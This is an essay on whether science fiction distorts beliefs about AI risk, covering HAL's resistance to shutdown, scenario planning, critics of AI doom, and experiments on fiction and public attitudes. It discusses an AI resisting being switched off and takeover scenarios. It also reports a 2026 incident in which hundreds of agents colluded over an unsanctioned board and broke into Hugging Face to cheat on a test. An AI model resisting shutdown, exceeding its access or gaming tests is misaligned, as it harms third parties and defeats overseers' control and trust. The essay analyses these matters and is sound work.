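To get an argument from the film, the viewer has to ask why HAL resists being switched off. HAL tells the surviving astronaut that the mission is too important to put at risk. A machine that is switched off can't complete a mission, or do almost anything else, so a machine competently pursuing almost any aim would have some reason to stay on. But designers might be able to give the machine a stronger reason to accept being switched off.

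But HAL also says it is afraid as it loses its memory. A viewer who focuses on that scene may decide that an AI would resist because it would fear death, as a person does. That explanation would apply only to machines with something like human fear, and it suggests different precautions. The film contains both explanations, and watching it again won't settle which is true of real machines.

### The feeling of having learned something

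Gregory Currie, in *Cracks in the glass*, is more doubtful that fiction teaches. He compares a novelist to a ski instructor who has no footage of champion skiers and shows the class an animated cartoon instead. The class can slow the cartoon down and study every turn, but unlike footage, it doesn't record what a skier did. It contains only what the instructor believes, or what would look good. Currie suspects that novelists are in an even worse position, like instructors who ski badly and have added goblins to liven up the lesson.

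Currie was writing about literary novels and the finer points of moral thought. He doesn't object to everyday judgments about people's motives, or to simple stories that convey the horror of slavery. Applying his doubts to AI therefore extends his argument, but the case for doing so seems strong. Readers of Henry James can compare his characters with people they have met, but when *2001* came out in 1968, nobody had met a machine like HAL.

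Currie gives two reasons why people might fail to notice this. The first is that people adjust their beliefs to fit strong feelings, even when an invented event caused those feelings. He cites research in which even well-educated viewers of Oliver Stone's film *JFK* became much more inclined to believe in a wide conspiracy behind Kennedy's assassination. The second is that people don't bother to check information that seems irrelevant to their own lives. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, people read an account of a crime and recommended a sentence. The account included false details that made the crime seem worse, printed in red and clearly marked as false. People who had to search for digits while they read still tended to recommend longer sentences because of those details.

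Film viewers are rarely searching for digits, but Currie suggests that complicated style can have the same distracting effect. This is only a suggestion, and he describes his arguments as a "rag bag" of common sense and social psychology. Still, they show how a viewer moved by HAL's pleading could mistake the force of the scene for an understanding of machines, which Currie calls the "illusion of insight". Wei Dai's readers would face the same danger, since an illusory insight presumably feels like a real one. The remedy is to restate the idea without the story and see whether it still seems right. The argument about unfinished missions still seems fairly sound when restated this way, but the claim that a computer would be afraid is much less convincing without HAL's voice.

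Writers may learn more from stories than their audiences do. Uckelman (2024), in *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology*, argues that plotting a short story is a way to construct an argument. The writer starts with a "what if?" question, gives the characters motives, and must be able to explain every action by what came before. In one of her examples, people in the future store much of their memory online, and someone moves to a place without a connection. A philosopher writing an academic paper about this might first have to defend the theory that a phone can be part of a person's mind, while a fiction writer can assume it and work out what follows.

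This freedom makes stories useful for exploring consequences, but not for establishing them. If a writer imagines a computer that will do anything to finish its mission, it follows naturally that the computer will resist being switched off, and working through the plot may reveal methods of resistance that nobody had considered. But someone still has to ask whether anybody would build such a computer. Uckelman also compares heroes and villains to the two sides of an argument, with the ending as its conclusion. A weakness of this comparison is that the author decides which side wins.

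### Planning without probabilities

Security planners have a practical reason to invent stories. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 blamed them partly on a "failure of imagination", because officials hadn't foreseen that terrorists would use airliners as weapons. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper on predicting how AI will affect war, describes policymakers as haunted by that failure and increasingly willing to use fictional scenarios, including war games and science fiction.

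The older method was to list the possible outcomes, estimate the probability and impact of each, and rank them. In its simplest form, the ranking uses a single formula:

expected loss = probability × size of the loss

An attack that has a 0.1% chance of happening and would do 50,000 units of damage has an expected loss of 50. A routine problem that has a 20% chance and would do 100 units has an expected loss of 20, so the attack deserves more attention. A planner who rounds 0.1% down to zero will rank the attack last. Montgomery and Nelson think that planners often do this, and note that before 2001 the FBI and the FAA failed to act on warnings about aircraft as weapons because they found the plot "highly unlikely". Ranking dangers by expected loss also covers only those that somebody has listed. And when nobody knows the probabilities, planners tend to rely on mental shortcuts such as availability.

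Lee Clarke's possibilistic thinking avoids these problems by leaving out probabilities and concentrating on consequences. Montgomery and Nelson's best example, which they take from Clarke, is Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise built around an imaginary smallpox attack. The exercise showed that hospitals couldn't cope with a surge of patients, that state and federal authorities would clash, and that planners had thought of civilians only as victims, when they would need civilians' help. These lessons are useful in almost any epidemic, so their value doesn't depend on how likely a smallpox attack is.

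A planner could treat the claim about switching off an AI in the same way, by supposing that an AI did resist and asking who could cut the power, whether copies would be running elsewhere, and whether anyone would know about them. The planner can look for answers without deciding how likely resistance is, and can learn something useful even if no AI ever resists.

Planners have to consider probability when precautions cost money. A precaution is worth buying if the chance of needing it is greater than its cost divided by the loss it would prevent. If spending $1 million would prevent $10 billion of damage, the precaution is worth buying at any probability above 1 in 10,000. Part of the possibilistic approach still works here, because a planner can be confident that a danger's probability is above such a low threshold without having a good estimate of it. But if there are fifty such precautions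 and only enough money for five, the planner has to compare probabilities.

Planners who refuse to compare the likelihoods of different scenarios can do great harm. Montgomery and Nelson cite the "one percent doctrine", under which American officials were to treat a threat with a 1% chance of being real as if it were certain. They blame the doctrine for the hypervigilance about Iraq's weapons programmes, which they call a tragic example of possibilistic thinking taken to its limit.

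### Rules for inventing scenarios

Montgomery and Nelson still favour fictional scenarios because officials already have familiar stories in mind, and examining scenarios deliberately is better than letting well-known ones shape judgment unnoticed. People also tend to assume that the future will resemble the past. A good scenario can help planners notice this and other assumptions they hold about the world, and decide which signs of danger to look for in a mass of intelligence reports.

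But people still estimate probabilities when a written scenario leaves them out. A planner with one scenario tends to anchor on it, and even a planner with several may fix on a favourite. When a government agency commissions a story about a particular threat, the threat starts to look more likely because people have explored it. The conjunction fallacy makes a detailed scenario more convincing than a sketchy one. Frightened people also confuse being vulnerable to something with being likely to suffer it. And because people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, a planner may try to avoid a catastrophe whatever the sacrifice. For these reasons, Montgomery and Nelson expect doomsday stories about AI to be especially troublesome.

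Nancy Kanwisher, who wrote about these biases in 1989, gave a Cold War example. About 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for it meant keeping missiles ready to launch immediately, which made an accidental war more likely. These scenarios came from analysts rather than Hollywood, so excluding entertainers doesn't remove the bias.

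Montgomery and Nelson's rules are meant to keep the imagination and limit the damage:

- Planners should consider a varied set of scenarios, including commonplace ones, and shouldn't treat any single one as typical.
- Each scenario should be a "minimal rewrite of the future", with no heroic assumptions about technology, and should respect what governments and armies can really do. Armed forces take years to buy and test a new system, for example, and an enemy won't adopt AI perfectly either.
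- Within those limits, it should still contain an idea new enough to make planners think of something they hadn't considered.
- Anyone who borrows a metaphor or idea from science fiction should say so openly and build it into a specific scenario, where others can examine it.
- People who know the technology should help to write the scenarios and should include threats that already exist.

The rule about borrowed ideas addresses one of Yudkowsky's worries fairly directly. If an official's picture of AI comes from *The Terminator*, it does less harm written down as an assumption than left unspoken in a meeting. Requiring several scenarios also shows planners more than one outcome, though without probabilities they still have to guess how much weight to give each one.

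The "minimal rewrite" rule is harder to defend for AI. Montgomery and Nelson wanted planners to avoid assuming, among other things, an imminent singularity or machine-learning methods that didn't yet exist. This would have excluded a good deal of nonsense. But researchers have invented important new methods since 2020, so a planner who followed the rule strictly would have prepared for machines that were soon out of date. A planner could have imagined the September 11 attacks with very little rewriting, because they needed no new technology. But the hypothesis that impressed Wei Dai requires a large rewrite, so the rule would exclude it however good the arguments for it were.

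Montgomery and Nelson's treatment of the paperclip maximiser shows the same difficulty. They call the scenario "extraordinarily implausible" and complain that its dark humour distracts from likelier dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power. Wei Dai's commenter had cited the same scenario as an example of serious analysis. Both have a point. A disaster involving paperclips is extremely unlikely, but the scenario illustrates the much broader possibility that a machine could cause a catastrophe while pursuing a harmless-sounding aim. Seizing power might be one of the steps. In Montgomery and Nelson's version, the machine also fights humanity in a war over resources, but Bostrom's story of the giant calculator illustrates the same possibility without a war.

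Their paper is an argument based on earlier research, and it reports no trial in which planners who followed the rules made better predictions than those who didn't.

### Does the best story come true?

A much bolder idea is that we can help predict the real future by asking which future would make the best story. One proponent, who labelled the idea speculative, described a plot to people in three online chat groups. In the plot, a group called the Thinkers foresees that humanity will build a hyper-intelligent machine without human morality. They decide that the only way to prevent a disaster is to build a moral one first, though they don't yet know how. People most often predicted that the Thinkers would build a flawed machine and cause the disaster themselves.

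The proponent gave two reasons to take such answers seriously. Storytelling might be a way of modelling the world, especially other people, and history makes exciting reading. But historians and their readers choose the exciting parts, so the history people remember was bound to look like a good story. In *Making History Available*, Yudkowsky makes the related point that fiction isn't drawn from the same distribution as the real universe, and he recommends that people let real history move them more than it usually does.

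The proponent also reported using the method to predict Donald Trump's election before anyone else in their social circle. One such success is only weak evidence for the method. If the method made his victory certain and ordinary forecasting gave it a 25% chance, the result would multiply the odds in favour of the method by four, raising someone's confidence in it from 1% to about 4%. Even that small increase assumes that the proponent would have remembered and reported a failure.

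A fair test would use many cases. A commenter suggested disguising episodes from history, such as the founding of the United States or the rise of Hitler, and asking people how the story should end. Researchers would also need to include episodes in which little happened, and compare the answers with those of people who simply predicted that things would go on as before. Nobody seems to have run such a test.

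One reason to expect a poor result is that many stories are cautionary tales, and a warning that works prevents what it describes. Another is that people disagree about what makes a good story. One participant in the chat groups wanted the machine to learn that humans are worth keeping and fall in love with one of the Thinkers, so the method can predict either doom or romance from the same premise.

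Applied to the claim about switching off an AI, the method predicts resistance, because a film would have little plot if the crew could easily turn off the computer. It would give that answer whether or not real machines resist, so its likelihood ratio is one. The method may be better at predicting how people will react than how machines will behave. Someone who read the proponent's post before publication suggested that asking how a project would turn out in a novel shows how the public will feel about it, and that people who sound like the doomed characters in a story may struggle to win support.

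## The charge that fear of AI comes from science fiction

Many critics think good-story bias explains why people fear AI. If fiction makes dramatic futures feel likely, an AI takeover is a likely example, because it was a stock plot long before anyone could build such an AI. When the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that creating AI might be the last big event in human history, Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil* answered that he was "retelling an age-old science fiction creation myth".

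### The critics' case

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made the case at length in a talk, *Superintelligence* (2016), subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He called the computer that takes over the world "a staple scifi trope", but he began with the arguments for it. He broke down the case in Bostrom's book of the same name into six premises:

- Thinking minds exist.
- Brains are ordinary matter, so a computer could in principle do what they do.
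- Minds far smarter than ours are possible.
- Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
- An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics.
- Whatever else it wanted, it would want to improve itself, and each improvement would make it better at the next.

If all six are true, a machine could pass from human intelligence to something far greater before anyone could react.

Cegłowski doubted the later steps most. He argued that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to know whether it can keep increasing. Being smarter doesn't guarantee control, since even Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier. A brain surgeon can't become more skilled by finding the part of the brain that is good at surgery and operating on it, and an artificial mind may be as interconnected as a brain. Human abilities also depend on a whole civilisation, so Intel's best chip designers would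 need centuries to make a chip on a desert island. And a brilliant machine might have no ambition, like the smartest person Cegłowski ever met, a roommate who lay around playing World of Warcraft.

He then argued from what he called the outside view, saying that if people in robes come to your door and make a brilliant case that a UFO is on its way, you can reasonably distrust them even if you can't find the flaw. He thought belief in superintelligence resembled a religion, with an all-powerful being, an approaching day of judgment and a need for donations. He also compared the idea of superintelligence to string theory, because it was fun to think about and "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". When an idea can't be tested, people can keep believing it because it is exciting. The novelist Cory Doctorow endorsed the talk on Boing Boing (2016) and called the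 idea of superintelligence "fundamentally evidence-free".

In *We're told to fear robots* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker explained where fictional machines get their motives. Humans evolved by competing with one another, he argued, so our intelligence comes with a drive to dominate rivals and gather resources, but an intelligence designed by engineers needn't have any such drive. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* makes the same argument about the survival instinct. The blog post *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) adds a reason why writers supply these motives anyway, tracing the machine that wakes up vengeful to "equal parts anthropomorphism and narrative necessity". A computer that wants nothing makes a poor villain, and audiences who have seen many vengeful machines may forget that writers gave them their motives.

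Recent critics also point out that some of the best-known warnings are stories. Two examples from 2025 are *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. El Louadi (2025) groups them as "existential-risk narratives" in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast, *AGI* (2025), to *AI 2027* and called it "an elaborate science fiction scenario". The New Statesman (2025) reviewer thought the best part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book was a three-chapter story about an AI called Sable that starts a series of pandemics.

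### Paperclips and likelier dangers

Critics most often target the paperclip maximiser. Pinker called this kind of scenario "self-refuting" because people would have to be clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. The machine would also have to be clever enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand what its makers meant.

Pinker's second combination conflicts with his own insistence that being smart is different from wanting something. By the same reasoning, a machine could understand what its makers meant and still not want to do it. The machine in the scenario must have the wrong aim, but it need not be stupid. Cegłowski made a better objection, that a complex mind would probably have complex motives. He argued that a paperclip maximiser would be more likely to write poems about paperclips than to destroy the universe.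 He may be right, but nobody knows, and a machine with many motives could still have dangerous ones.

A separate complaint is that the scenario draws attention away from more likely dangers. Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine that the physicists who built the atomic bomb had worried only about setting fire to the atmosphere and forgotten that they were making a nuclear weapon. He thought the pressing questions were how people use AI to exploit other people, how careless designers build harmful behaviour into automated systems, and what constant surveillance does to the balance of power. *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype*, a Physics Today review of a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, objects that too many people write about superintelligence when problems such as "algorithmic injustice" are more urgent. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere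 near reality* (2026), Bender is also more concerned about immediate risks than about the end of humanity.

Bostrom's advice to give more weight to boring hypotheses supports this complaint. A program that unfairly turns down loan applications would make a much duller film than a robot war, so people may well neglect it. But the complaint is about priorities, so someone could accept all of it and still think an AI takeover has a 5% chance of happening. It also assumes that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another, which needs evidence. Some people attend to both. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety*, a review of the novelist's 2026 book, praises his account of biased systems and concentrated power and urges people who worry about AI takeover to recruit him.

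The bomb comparison also raises a problem for Cegłowski's argument. He called the fear about the atmosphere legitimate, and said the physicists who checked it could trust their answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Yet he also said that our understanding of the mind is about where alchemy was in the seventeenth century. If so, nobody can reassure us about AI the way the physicists could about the atmosphere. Ignorance on that scale is a reason to distrust confident predictions of safety as much as confident predictions of disaster.

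### Origin, cause and truth

"That's just science fiction" can mean at least three things: that the idea of an AI takeover came from fiction, that people believe it because of fiction, or that it is false. People often infer one of these claims from another, and most of these inferences are invalid.

| Inference | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The idea came from fiction, so people believe it because of fiction. | No | Someone can meet an idea in a novel and accept it later because of an argument. |
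| People believe it because of fiction, so the idea came from fiction. | No | A film can spread an idea that a scientist had first. |
| The idea came from fiction, so it is false. | No | Novelists sometimes describe things that later happen. |
| People believe it because of fiction, so it is false. | No | A belief held for a bad reason can still be true. |
| People believe it only because of fiction, so they have no good reason to believe it. | Usually | An invented event is not evidence, unless the author had real foresight. |
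| It is false, so people must believe it because of fiction. | No | Bad arguments and misread evidence also mislead people. |

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which the physicist Leo Szilard read before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 a sceptic could have said, correctly, that atomic bombs came from science fiction, but this would have had no bearing on whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction, which physicists were already testing.

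Cegłowski mostly avoids the fallacy. He argues against the premises before he describes the believers, which is the right order, because explaining why people are wrong is useful only once there is some reason to think they are. Pinker is less careful in *Enlightenment Now*, the book his article comes from. He writes that availability and a bias towards bad news tend to inflate people's estimates of extreme risks. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* reports that the pages he cites for this causal claim mention neither bias. The critique adds that scientific warnings and religious prophecies have completely different foundations, even if both tell people to beware.

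### When origin matters

The origin of a belief matters when the belief has no independent support. Someone who expects a robot war only because of a film should return to the probability they would have given it without the film, which may not be zero.

Where a fear of AI comes from also matters to people who rely on others' judgment. Most people can't assess the technical arguments, so they give some weight to how many researchers are worried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that studying the evidence would worry 20% of researchers if the danger were real and 2% if it weren't. Hearing that a randomly chosen researcher is worried should then multiply your odds that the danger is real by ten (20 ÷ 2), which would raise a 10% probability to about 53%.

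Suppose that novels and films worry another 20% of researchers whether or not the danger is real. The proportions become 40% and 22%, so learning that a researcher is worried should multiply your odds by only 1.8, moving you from 10% to about 17%. If critics could show that fiction influences researchers in this way, outsiders would have good reason to give researchers' worry less weight, but no reason to go below 10%. Outsiders could also recover much of the lost information by asking researchers for their reasons, which can be checked without knowing whether fiction influenced the researchers.

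Likewise, if some of the researchers who aren't worried dismiss the danger because it sounds like a film, the group's lack of worry is weaker evidence for an outsider than it seems.

### Resemblance to a film

Almost any danger from technology resembles some story. Pinker's list of tales in which technological pride leads to ruin includes Prometheus, Pandora, Icarus, Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and Frankenstein, along with more than 250 films about the end of the world. Nuclear weapons fit several of these, yet Pinker treats nuclear war as a serious challenge. He must therefore use something other than resemblance to stories to decide which dangers are real. For nuclear war, he presumably uses evidence about the weapons.

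He also wrote that once evil robots seemed "too kitschy to take seriously", people began to worry instead about machines that follow instructions too literally, a fear he traced to the stories of King Midas and the genie with three wishes. He thus conceded that the newer worry is not the plot of *The Terminator*. But if resembling either *The Terminator* or the Midas story is enough to make a worry fiction, it is hard to see what worry about AI would not count as fiction.

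The scenarios that concern researchers differ from the films in ways that affect what people should do. The machine needn't hate anyone, as in Bostrom's calculator example. It needn't be conscious either, although Cegłowski's version of the paperclip maximiser "becomes sentient", as machines do in the films, before it does any harm. There may be no single moment when the machine becomes sentient. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned about the dangers of AI, told National Geographic that machine intelligence will keep developing unevenly, without crossing a threshold into a world of sentient machines as in the movies. There may also be no war for humans to win, which is why Bostrom thought correcting for good-story bias might make people more worried.

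These differences answer the charge that researchers have simply copied the films, but they don't show that the researchers are right. A writer could keep the basic plot, in which people make something that destroys them, and change every detail that critics mock. Sable's pandemics are fictional too, although they are more sophisticated than a robot with a gun.

Dismissing a danger because it sounds like science fiction also means basing beliefs about the real world on fiction. If two worlds had identical computers, companies and research, but *The Terminator* was made in only one of them, the danger from AI would be the same in both. Someone who would take that danger seriously only in the world without the film is relying on the film as much as someone who fears AI because of it.

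### The people who built the arguments

Critics have a good answer to some of this, which is that even if the arguments can stand without fiction, the people who built them grew up on it. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, says that current debates about AI rest on speculation developed from still older ideas by Vinge in the 1990s and by the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Yudkowsky in the 2000s. Farrell was reviewing a book by the science journalist Adam Becker, who is harsher. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, he described the beliefs of Silicon Valley's leaders as old political and religious ideas "filtered through bad readings of science fiction". The novelist Charles Stross argued in a 2023 article, later discussed by Bender and Hanna, that technology billionaires are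 trying to build the classic American science fiction they read when they were young. Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book made a similar point. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* said that the book builds on Yudkowsky's roots as a writer of fan fiction, and The Listener said that science fiction has been giving the same warning for more than a century.

The charge is largely right about where the fear came from, as Wei Dai's debt to Vinge's novel illustrates. The connection goes back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing said in a lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and mentioned Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* for comparison. But Turing also gave a reason that anyone can assess without reading Butler, which was that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers.

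It is harder to establish that science fiction causes the worry. People who like thinking about machines may both read science fiction and go into AI, without the one causing the worry they feel about the other. Studies of what AI researchers read can help test this. The genre doesn't produce a single opinion, since Doctorow and Stross write science fiction and are among the critics. Even Cegłowski's proposed remedy was "better scifi". He recommended Stanisław Lem and the Strugatsky brothers, who had lived through war and totalitarian rule and were humbler about what technology could do. He evidently thinks fiction can improve people's judgment as well as spoil it.

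The rejoinder is stronger if critics apply it to researchers' choice of questions. A whole field could end up with the same skewed view as the filmgoer who learns only about the exciting futures. If clever people spend thirty years developing arguments about the disaster in their favourite novels, equally likely disasters will have hardly any supporting arguments, because nobody has looked for such arguments. The remedy is to look harder for the neglected disasters, which is close to what Cegłowski and Bender want.

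Farrell follows Becker in calling the visions he criticises "not inherently stupid", and suggests that the first breakthroughs in AI might never have happened without them. If he is right, fiction helped to produce real machines as well as beliefs about machines, and people can now study the machines directly.

### What the machines have done

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it, and they went ahead even though their reasoning showed they recognised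 that the attack was outside their task.

This is the central idea of the paperclip scenario on a small scale. Capable systems pursuing a dull aim caused real harm that nobody had asked for, without hating anyone. The episode also makes some of the critics' claims out of date. Pinker reassured readers in 2018 that engineers test AI before they use it, and that no program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". These agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems during a test. Cegłowski's complaint that the subject could not be studied by experiment was fair in 2016, but METR's investigators had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

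Cheating on a test is far less serious than killing people, and the break-in doesn't show that AI will wipe out humanity or that these agents wanted power for its own sake. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced the behaviour. The incident also isn't evidence that a machine could improve itself beyond human control over a weekend.

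Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, takes a more sceptical view of the episode, arguing that OpenAI hadn't restricted the agents properly and that people panicked because they accepted the industry's own stories about how powerful its products are. Poor restrictions help to explain how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them then attacked another company. Poor engineering also looks more like a reason to worry than a reason for calm, although Cegłowski had offered it as one of his arguments against the alarmists. He argued that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of building a superintelligence with perfectly stable values.

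Science fiction plots still shaped the discussion. TechRadar's headline called the attack "Science fiction that happened", and other headlines said that the agent had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, objected to that word in Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that it did so by cheating. He was right that the agents hadn't rebelled. But the scenarios that worry researchers never required a rebellion, so anyone who finds its absence comforting is still judging the danger by what happens in films.

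The incident is relevant to the claim about truth but not to the claim about origin. It also makes the claim about cause harder to sustain, since people who worry about AI can now point to something that happened. But they also have to accept evidence against their view. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse them of making claims that no evidence could disprove. The essay was first published on the website of Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. The three have an obvious interest in the matter, but the accusation deserves an answer. If a break-in is evidence that disaster is more likely, then a long period in which capable agents have similar opportunities and don't take them must be evidence that it is less likely. People who are worried could say in advance how long that period would have to be.

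## Does fiction change what the public believes about AI?

Some critics say that films make people afraid of AI, and researchers can test this by showing people fiction and asking what they believe. Good-story bias requires fiction to change how likely people think a future is, not just how afraid they are of it. A filmgoer can come to dislike robots without thinking a robot war is any more likely, and most research on fiction and AI has measured likes and dislikes.

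### Picking up beliefs from stories

People pick up beliefs from stories, even when they know the stories are fiction. In a 2006 experiment by the psychologists Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio, people read four stories that each mentioned eight facts, half of them wrongly. A character might say correctly that sailors use a sextant to navigate by the stars, or wrongly that they use a compass. The readers then took a general knowledge test.

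Some participants heard a warning, before the stories or before the test, that fiction writers often take liberties with facts. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti (2017) recount in *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief* that people who heard the warning made fewer mistakes overall but were no less likely to repeat the errors in the stories. Stokke would say that the warning removed their justification for believing what the characters said, but they seem to have kept the beliefs anyway.

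Few people have strong views about sextants, so fiction can easily change what they believe about them. The setting of a story also seems to matter. The psychologist David Rapp and colleagues found that readers used information from fantastical stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they used information from everyday stories. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, suggest that readers of science fiction and fantasy may find it easier to keep the story separate from what they know. If so, experiments with realistic stories may lead us to overestimate how much robot films affect beliefs.

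Green and Brock's experiment on absorption tested broader beliefs. Participants read about a girl who goes shopping with her sister and is stabbed to death by a psychiatric patient. Some thought they were reading a newspaper report and others a short story. This made no difference to how absorbed they were or what they believed afterwards. Readers who were more absorbed agreed more strongly that shopping malls are unsafe, that psychiatric patients need supervision and that the world is unjust. The belief about malls is at least close to a judgment of probability.

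Green and Brock checked whether people who already thought malls were dangerous found the story more absorbing. They had 50 new participants fill in the questionnaire about their beliefs five to nine weeks before reading the story. These earlier beliefs didn't predict how absorbed the participants became, but some other trait, such as being easily influenced, could still explain both the absorption and the beliefs. A better test would make some readers more absorbed than others and compare their beliefs. Green tried this in 2004 by telling some readers to relax as if they were at home and others to think carefully about the story's arguments. The instructions didn't affect how absorbed they were, so the study couldn't show whether absorption changes beliefs.

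A story's influence may also grow over time. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007), Markus Appel and Tobias Richter gave 81 people either a story containing false claims or a control story. The false claims influenced those who read them, and the effect was larger in people questioned two weeks later than in those questioned immediately. Readers may remember a claim but forget that it came from a story. However, when Appel and other colleagues later showed people a film about a robot, its effects lasted for two weeks but didn't grow.

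Across 37 results from 7,376 people, the average correlation between encountering a story and holding beliefs that fit it is 0.17, so exposure to the story accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's beliefs (0.17² ≈ 0.03). The results vary a good deal between experiments, and nobody has established why. Stories can change beliefs a little, but the average doesn't measure the effect of any particular film or the effect of stories on beliefs about AI.

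### Killer robots, menacing pictures and a kind robot

Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to frighten people. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this in a survey of 1,000 Americans, which they described in Good Authority and published in full in 2018.

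Calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" made people no more opposed to them than a neutral description did. Carpenter had found the same in an earlier survey and concluded that the weapons themselves frighten people, whatever anyone calls them.

Young and Carpenter also asked people which popular films and series they had seen from a list. Half, chosen at random, answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that they would have science fiction in mind. On average the reminder had no significant effect. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than others, and more opposed still if they had just been reminded of it.

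These two findings about heavy viewers differ in strength. People chose how much science fiction to watch, so heavy viewers may differ from other people in many ways unrelated to films. The reminder was assigned at random, so its effect is better evidence that fiction affected their opinion. But the effect appeared only within one small group, and such results often fail to replicate.

When respondents explained their opposition in their own words, most gave moral or tactical reasons and few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter took this as a sign that the public's fears are mostly about the weapons themselves. They may be right, although people in anchoring experiments also deny that an irrelevant number has influenced them.

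Pictures from films seem to have little effect by themselves. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,936 American adults to see either no picture or pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots or menacing film AIs. The menacing ones were a Terminator, the logo of Skynet (the AI that starts the nuclear war in those films) and the *Avengers* villain Ultron. Some people also read a sentence saying AI could improve lives, one saying it could "spell the end of humanity", or both. Everyone then answered three questions about developing, funding and banning AI, which gave each person a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

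The pictures alone made no significant difference. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film AIs and read only the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the virtual assistants and read only the hopeful sentence. A picture of a Terminator may have little effect unless someone connects it to real AI. But the combined effect of pictures and text was small, and looking briefly at a picture of a robot is very different from watching a film.

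Appel and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch a whole film, either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief who makes friends with his service robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about a man who says he has built a time machine. Both groups were equally absorbed. Those who saw *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what such robots might do for elderly people, by one point on a five-point scale. But they were not significantly more willing to use or buy one, either straight afterwards or two weeks later.

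The experiment did reveal a possible indirect route from the film to willingness. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 of a point more feeling that such robots fitted the person's own values, and each point of that feeling went with 0.79 of a point more willingness. The size of the indirect effect is the product of the three steps:

1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30

The total difference in willingness between the two groups, however, was only 0.16, which could easily be chance. So if the indirect route is real, something else must have offset it. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a robot carer puts some people off. Random assignment determined only the first step in the chain, not whether students found robots compatible with their values. With a sample of only 56, the study could also have missed a real effect on willingness.

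The clearest result is that one film gave people a more definite picture of a technology they had barely thought about. This content effect could matter a good deal if the film were *The Terminator*, because people who got their first clear idea of advanced AI from it would picture a metal soldier.

### Do science fiction fans think differently?

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked the same 1,936 Americans what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Almost half said something general, such as "robots" or "computers". About 11% mentioned a work of science fiction, and fewer than 2% mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet. Another 3% or so said that AI might take over or end the world.

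This is far less than in Yudkowsky's conversations, where films or Asimov's robots came up first more than half the time. Those conversations were about very advanced AI and took place before 2007, whereas the survey was from 2020, when many people had an AI assistant on their phone. Many respondents also typed only a word or two. Even so, his experience looks like a poor guide to what the American public thinks of first.

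People who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention it, but they weren't more likely to describe AI as a danger. On average, their support for AI was no higher or lower than other people's. Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of the same people again about six months later and found that the amount of science fiction people watched didn't predict any overall change in support.

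The link between watching science fiction and supporting AI seemed to depend on people's other habits. Among those who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans were more supportive of AI than people who rarely watched the genre (2.89 against 2.30 on a scale from 0 to 4). But among the fans, those who often talked about technology with friends and family were much less supportive than those who never did (1.77 against 2.65). Brewer and colleagues suggest that news about AI, which was mostly favourable at the time, made the friendly machines in films seem more relevant, while people tended to dwell on the frightening ones in conversation. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing at least the second result. All these combinations of habits together accounted for less than 1% of the variation in support.

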